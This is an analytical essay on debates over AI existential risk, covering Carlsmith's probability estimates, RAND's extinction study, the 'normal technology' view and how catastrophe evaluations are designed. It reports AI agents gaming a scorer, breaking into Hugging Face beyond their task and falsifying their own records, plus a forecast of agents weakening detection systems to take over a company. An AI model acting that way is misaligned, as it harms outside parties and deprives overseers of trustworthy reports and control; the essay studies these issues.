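In Bostrom's scenario, an AI system becomes unstoppable by improving itself. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, and soon it is so far ahead of people that it can anticipate whatever they try. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

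The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). In many fields, each new discovery takes more research effort than the last. A process with many steps is also limited by its slowest step, so a system that can write software in seconds may still have to wait months for a chip factory or a physical experiment. On this view, self-improvement could produce steady progress without ever leading to an explosion in capability.

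This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument and a smaller one for Carlsmith's, which does not depend on an intelligence explosion or even a single dominant system. Carlsmith points out that no one human rules the world's chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees have lost out to humans. Many AI systems with different aims could together end up running most of the economy and leave people with no real say. They might steal money or break into computers, but they might also gain much of their power by selling useful services.

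However, a slower process gives people time to respond, and Carlsmith takes this seriously. Being better than humans is very different from being able to do anything. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and the defenders would have AI of their own. The comparison with animals also has limits, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

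How useful the extra time is depends partly on whether smaller accidents come first. Carlsmith expects a good number of them, and he notes that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that people have largely avoided human cloning. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" put more trust in this kind of adjustment. Carlsmith's discouraging example is climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the danger in the 1980s.

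Soares expects much less warning. He thinks dangerous ability arrives suddenly, because a microscopic weapon whose design is 90% right would not do 90% of the damage. Carlsmith answered that aeroplanes at first flew only hundreds of feet and then improved. He added that a sudden takeover is harder to describe believably without microscopic machines, engineered biology or nearly unlimited hacking. This looks like their main disagreement, and neither has much evidence to settle it.

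### Why people might never recover

People might not recover from losing control of AI as they have from wars, plagues and the collapse of states, because the systems would go on resisting. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might compromise and share power with such systems, but he doubts that the arrangement would last if the systems had long-term aims and kept seeking more power. Critch and Krueger include permanence in their definition of prepotence, so the only remaining question is whether anyone can build a prepotent system.

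Carlsmith estimates a 95% probability that humans permanently losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, which leaves a small chance that the machines would go on to create a good future. He thinks sharing power with AI may one day be the right thing to do, but that people should choose it deliberately.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six gives the chance that they all hold. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Each running product in the table is a premise's probability multiplied by the probabilities of all the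 premises before it.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
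| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 0.051, or the 5% he reports. Halving any one of them halves the result, to about 2.6%. Replacing his 40% for humanity losing power with the superforecasters' 5%, while keeping his other figures, gives about 0.6%.

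Carlsmith did not think the figure was precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had revised.

The two columns are surprisingly close up to the point of trillion-dollar damage, which Carlsmith puts at 14% and the superforecasters at 10%. (That is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion.) Nearly all the disagreement is about what follows. The superforecasters thought people would very probably contain such systems even after such damage. They were also much less sure that a permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith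 regards as largely a question of ethics. He moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and superforecasters have not been tested much on questions this distant. Open Philanthropy, his employer, paid for the exercise, and the result went against his report.

Soares thinks that the method itself makes the answer too low. Somebody who has no idea about any of the premises might give each one 50%, which makes 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, although the person knows no more in either case. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, something has gone badly wrong with how people manage it, and the chance of worse should rise. Soares's own figures for a version with three premises are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking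 AI an existential risk?"* makes the related criticism that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith knew about this problem when he wrote the report. His appendix includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also replied to Soares that some claims really do require several things to go wrong. In those cases, it is right to multiply the probabilities.

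The superforecasters' answers give some support to Soares. When Good Judgment asked them about all six premises together, they said 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Part of that gap may arise because multiplying the group's median answers need not give its median answer to the whole question. The bias probably exists, but nobody has shown that it is large enough to turn 5% into 77%. That difference comes mostly from what Carlsmith and Soares believe about how hard it is to make AI safe.

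### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently, most of the evidence in this debate came from small experiments and comparisons with animals. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the break-in. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, and their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

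OpenAI had been testing agents' hacking skill. It gave each agent its own target and meant to keep the agents apart. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some took charge and assigned work to the others. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and many of them had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

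The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks, but they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to get round, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

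The AI systems also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries. These entries were small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out having missed larger falsifications.

The incident strengthens the argument most on planning. The agents worked on a shared project for days, divided the work and achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, whereas in the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, people told the model to carry out the attack. The agents still do not meet Carlsmith's definition, which requires a system to outperform the best humans at something that brings power.

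The incident also supports the claim that training can produce aims nobody intended, though how strongly depends on what the agents' aim was. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, suggests that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task. That would make them more like Wiener's bottle factory than a system with secret plans. It would not make them much safer, since they broke into another company either way. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

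The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. The agents sought access, information and control over their own records because these helped them get a score, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their task, and several of those ended their runs early. An agent that cared about its own continued operation would not do that. The behaviour might still fit the theory if the agents were pursuing a group goal, since the group benefited, but Bostrom's argument is usually about a single system protecting itself.

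The incident is weak evidence about whether AI could overcome human resistance, because people hardly resisted for most of the week. The attack faded on 12 July when a large number of agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI reported that agents got further into OpenAI's own systems after that, but METR did not study that period. METR's findings provide no evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

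Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. She gives no scale for the 50% figure, and the later steps depend on people noticing nothing for a long time. But her six-month forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike most claims in this debate.

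The investigators also worked under limits that OpenAI set. They had six days on its premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove nonpublic information, although METR says the report notes any other important removal. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about the text. None of this casts doubt on the main findings, since they already embarrass OpenAI. But evidence on training and on the later break-ins is missing partly because OpenAI decided what the investigators could see.

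## Disputes over evidence, urgency and priorities

People could use AI to kill on an enormous scale without losing control of it. Whether such an attack could kill everyone depends largely on physics and biology, so it is easier to study than an AI system's aims. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, examined this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report.

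### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a project he proposed on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors as extinction.

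*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if all of them exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland.

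Disease was harder to dismiss as a way to wipe out humanity. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably get closer to 100%, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to find and kill them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team as concluding that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

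Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team call this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they could not say what AI would add to it.

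In any of these scenarios, an AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to win people's help and avoid detection, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers died. A person who wanted everyone dead could supply the aim and do some of the persuading, so misuse might be a little easier than if the AI had to meet every requirement itself. The last requirement looks the hardest to meet at present, since power stations and data centres need staff.

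The team began as sceptics but found a method that might prove them wrong, which makes that finding more believable. Their reassuring findings are weaker, because three people failing to think of a method is limited evidence that none exists. They also admit that an attacker could combine methods, for example by aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of an epidemic.

RAND's most reassuring conclusion, that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody or something intended it, applies only to the three methods it examined. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes a system that alters the Earth's environment for some other purpose and kills people as a side effect, much as Critch and Krueger feared. RAND also did not consider a future in which people survive but never regain control, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

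### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they deny that this will necessarily make it powerful, meaning able to change the world around it. They expect its effects, like those of electricity or the internet, to be very large but to take decades to arrive.

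"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of useful products and from people's adoption of them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the big gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

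Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of AI by limiting the power they give it, and they expect less from attempts to give it good aims. Many of the methods come from ordinary engineering, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard a system that pretends to be safe as an important engineering problem, but they think developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

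They favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm whatever its source. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they would improve email filters and browser security rather than try to build a model that never writes a deceptive message, because the model has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on publishing weights. They argue that knowledge of how to build such AI is already too widespread, and that if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw could put everyone at risk.

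A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. The essay relies instead on defenders having the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anyone can download them, they became mainly defensive tools. The essay admits that the early internet was a bad time for defenders and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. The original essay also leaves out military AI, a large gap for a government deciding what a weapons laboratory should test.

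### If AI speeds up AI research

People who expect AI to speed up AI research reply that slow adoption elsewhere may not matter. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, even though a hospital can take years to adopt a new program. If this set off the self-improvement that Bostrom described, the company could have a far more capable system before most of the economy had got used to the old one. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a hidden operation run by AI agents follows this pattern, with its early stages all taking place inside one company.

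Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, since developers already rely heavily on AI. They also doubt that more research means more progress, pointing to an analysis of over a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Their main argument is that the speed of research is irrelevant because the risks come mostly from deploying AI.

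The Hugging Face attack counts against that answer. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with a job, so a gradual process of earning access could not have screened them out. But some of the causes were ordinary mistakes of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to fix, including impossible tasks and poor separation between agents. The incident shows that harm can begin in the laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that research will accelerate out of control.

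The Federation of American Scientists produced its 2026 report *Converging Risks* with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The report groups opinions about AI into three perspectives. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped and that the dangers are fraud, wasted money and systems deployed too early. The "normal technology" view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The "autonomous power" view, which Carlsmith and Cotra broadly share, is that current progress may lead to systems that people cannot control.

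RAND assumed a very capable and hostile AI and asked whether the physical world would stop it, so its study fits none of these views neatly. The federation draws mainly on the last two views. That seems reasonable for cyber risk after the "Zero Energy" result, though warnings about hype are still useful when a company describes its own product. The federation's advice also falls between the camps. It wants resilience but says this should not excuse a failure to prevent risks at their source, and it would delay or restrict access to capabilities that favour attackers.

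### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others have made similar complaints. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, set out the reasoning as follows:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns politicians' attention to future systems.
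2. If it does these things, it distracts from harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. The second premise is doubtful too, because more money for AI could pay for work on present harms.

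*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of existential risks distracts the public from immediate ones. Its three online survey experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious the outcomes were.

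Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18. The critics' strongest support came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

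This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, and almost no evidence about research funding. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but an agency that spends £10 million on tests for loss of control cannot spend the same money on auditing benefit decisions for bias. The officials, companies and charities that make those choices did not take part in the experiments. Testing whether talk of extinction affects budgets would require tracing grants and finding out what would otherwise have received the money. National security priorities may displace work on bias just as easily, even if nobody believes AI could cause extinction.

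### What forecasts of extinction can show

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists these as the odds of extinction, although Ord's category also includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias. The same list includes a survey of 738 AI experts, whose median estimate was 5% for an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 5% is often quoted as the experts' chance of extinction, but the survey question was broader.

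Later estimates still differ. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. That range runs from a risk that a government could ignore to one that would be its most urgent problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of human extinction have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but forecasters of extinction have no comparable record or reliable model. Nobody can check afterwards whether they were well calibrated, either. Forecasters can avoid these problems by asking a more precise question, but the answer may not tell people what they wanted to know. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 was 95%, but the question defined parity by performance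 in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

Forecasts are still useful for finding out where people disagree. Good Judgment's version of Carlsmith's exercise traced most of the disagreement to what would follow a trillion-dollar disaster, which a single overall probability would not have shown.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning one that might turn out to be zero once researchers know more, so the term is less dismissive than it sounds. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. If misalignment is a risk of this kind, that is a good reason to fund measurements.

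### Precaution and its price

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He accuses the editors of *Nature* of forgetting this when they dismissed warnings from some leading AI scientists. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to set an extinction risk aside, because wrongly ignoring one would do far more harm than wrongly investigating one.

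Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Nobody had run large trials, so the engineers' judgement was the best evidence available. But Price accepts that expertise was much clearer in that case, because Thiokol's engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas leading AI researchers disagree about systems that nobody has built.

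Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the risk that people should accept from AI. Airlines know this rate because there are about 100,000 flights a day. No existing test could show that an AI system's chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 10 million, so requiring developers to show this before building a system would amount to a ban.

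The usual objection to weighing risks by expected harm is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet in return for an unlikely but enormous reward. Price replies that estimates for AI are far from tiny, but this does not address the concern that they are unfounded. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a 10% chance of extinction equals 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 10 million equals 800. These figures would lead to very different budgets, and the evidence is not strong enough to choose between them.

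Precaution can also do harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for the ability to halt dangerous AI work and describes every other path it covers as unacceptably risky. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people would lose benefits they value to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software to stop criminals, and even investigated a programmer for releasing some, but encryption later made online banking possible.

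These objections apply most strongly to bans and least to testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want a higher standard of proof for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who did not cause them, or bypass normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Price's principle is therefore a good argument for investigating extinction risks, but a much less complete argument for any particular restriction. It also does not settle how much to spend on the investigation. To decide that, a sponsor can ask which results would change a decision and whether they would arrive in time, as the federation recommends.

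### Tests that both camps could fund

Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise on research funding is healthy, and they recommend joint projects between researchers who disagree. The two camps have not issued a shared list of tests, but judging by their arguments, both should want several of the same ones.

| Test | If AI is a normal technology | If AI might escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Have a model attack a simulated network whose defenders also use AI | Measures whether AI favours attack or defence | Measures whether people can stop a system that has broken in |
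| See whether AI can talk people into something that costs them dearly | Checks a prediction that trained people will do about as well | Checks one of RAND's four requirements |
| Compare a model's behaviour when it does and does not appear to know that it is in a test | Finds unreliable products before release | Shows how far to trust the other tests |
| Let trusted experts try to obtain dangerous biological materials | Finds gaps in suppliers' checks, whoever the attacker is | Finds gaps that a hostile system could also use |
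| Track how much AI research runs without human help | Checks that automation is still gradual | Gives early warning of rapid self-improvement |

Some of these tests would need better designs than researchers have used so far. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one study of AI persuasion asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many do willingly, so it revealed little about whether a model could persuade someone to help with a crime. Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to do that, so they would have to ask for smaller sacrifices that people are still reluctant to make. "Zero Energy" had no human defenders, so neither camp can use its result to predict how an attack would end if people were defending against it.

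Both camps also need to know how attackers use AI in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers know strikingly little about this, and that the main public database of AI incidents depends on what journalists report. Controlled uplift studies can measure how much a model could help an attacker, but records of real attacks are needed to find out how often attackers use that help.

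## How a feared catastrophe becomes a test

Evaluators can't stage a pandemic to find out whether AI makes one more likely, so they work in stages, each of which leaves something out. They describe a scenario, list the steps it would need, choose one step, find a safe proxy for it and run a test. A threshold, if there is one, then determines what decision follows from the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. A second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that UK AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attack.

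| Link | Biology trial | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An untrained person makes and releases a dangerous virus | An attacker uses AI to cripple companies or public services |
| Step | Making the virus in a laboratory | Taking over a network after getting in |
| Proxy | Beginners attempt similar tasks with harmless materials | A model attacks a simulated network with no defenders |
| Result | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, then 6 of 10 with a newer version |
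| Threshold | None | None published |
| Decision | None that depended on the result | A minister wrote to business leaders after the first result |

### Choosing a step

Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each, so the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If AI doubles the chance at one step, the overall chance doubles. If AI doubles the chance at all five, the overall chance rises 32-fold. Testing only one step would not distinguish between these cases. Real steps are not independent, since a person who succeeds at one is probably better than average at the next. An attacker may also take a route that the evaluators did not list.

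Evaluators usually want to test the step that would stop most attackers, because help with an easy step changes little. They can misjudge which step that is. In the biology trial, beginners found assembling DNA and producing a virus much harder than pilot tests had suggested.

### Finding a proxy

A proxy can be easier or harder than the real task. The AI Security Institute made "The Last Ones" easier by leaving out defenders, and Hong and colleagues made their trial easier by giving beginners a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. But the beginners could not ask anybody for help, study at home or work more than four hours a day, and a real attacker would ignore all three rules. So the trial could be wrong in either direction, and nobody knows which error is larger.

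Evaluators borrow two terms from psychology for these problems. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim, and external validity if its results hold in other settings. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test. The test may work well for people, but the dog scores zero however clever it is, because it cannot read.

Evaluators tend to use proxies that a computer can mark because they cost less. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, warns that automation can favour what is easy to score over what evaluators want to know. It advises checking a sample of the computer's marks against human judgements.

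DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, shows the compromise. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI, developed it with CAISSI, partly to study uplift, or how much a novice could gain from a model. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models generally got about 50% of the questions right and the best about 67%. These scores measure only correct answers, while uplift also depends on whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and manage the practical work.

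### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the testers failed to draw it out, which evaluators call weak elicitation. The model might have refused the task, misread the instructions or run out of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, solved five of the institute's six longest hacking tasks every time. When the testers removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

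The institute knows the limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones, and because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for the test to measure them. It uses these tasks to estimate the longest job, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but the institute could not measure precisely by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the longest would take 12.

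Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting their prompts until the score rises, they may only have found prompts that suit those questions. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the questions and holding back the rest for the final score.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and it may do so without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. Separately, a model can cheat to raise its score by looking up the answers online, using a solution file that the testers left behind or deleting a check that it keeps failing.

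Keeping test questions secret helps with some of this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that began in summer 2026 and tests models on data they have not seen. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, which will come from only a few datasets and tasks.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory skills. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had internet access with AI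 tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Given five successes without AI, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 people with AI had succeeded.

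Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI, and 7.85 is the value for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.22, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1716) / 0.154², or about 77 people. So AI had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 22% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The team used a one-sided test, which needs fewer people, but in an exact form, which needs more, and these differences roughly cancel out.

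The team had expected much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given the study 90% power. Afterwards it calculated that the study had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, to about 17%. The 73% figure is somewhat higher than the formula above would give.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes AI getting in the way, making no difference and more than doubling the success rate. They put the probability that AI helped at least a little at 86%. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is reasonable evidence of a modest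 benefit, but it is weaker than a success on the main measure because the researchers turned to the combined analysis only after so few people had finished.

Elicitation is a problem here too. Participants in the AI group had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% never gave a model an image to analyse. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Beginners' clumsiness belongs in an estimate of how much AI helps beginners, but it makes the trial a poor guide to what a practised user could do. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

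The trial also relied mostly on models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only partway through. Its results therefore cannot rule out a larger benefit from the models of late 2026.

The trial's funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three companies whose models the trial used, and from two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Registering the main measure in advance and publishing the analysis code also made it harder for anyone to distort the result.

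### Ten attempts at a network

According to AISI, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version.

An exact 95% interval shows how little ten attempts can establish. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would be equally rare.

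| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | About 26% to 88% |

The exact method gives a wider range than the approximation that yields 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. Any true rate between 26% and 65% fits both results. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The testers would have needed about 45 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

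The newer Mythos version is probably better than the earlier one. Part of the evidence comes from a different test, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack involving industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the earlier Mythos version, but this does not show that the two are equally capable.

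All of the attempts were against the same network, which is a problem that more attempts would not solve. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, calls performance on the exact questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The intervals above are for benchmark accuracy. A thousand attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a precise success rate for that network but very little information about success rates on other networks. To estimate generalized accuracy, the institute would need to test models on many different networks.

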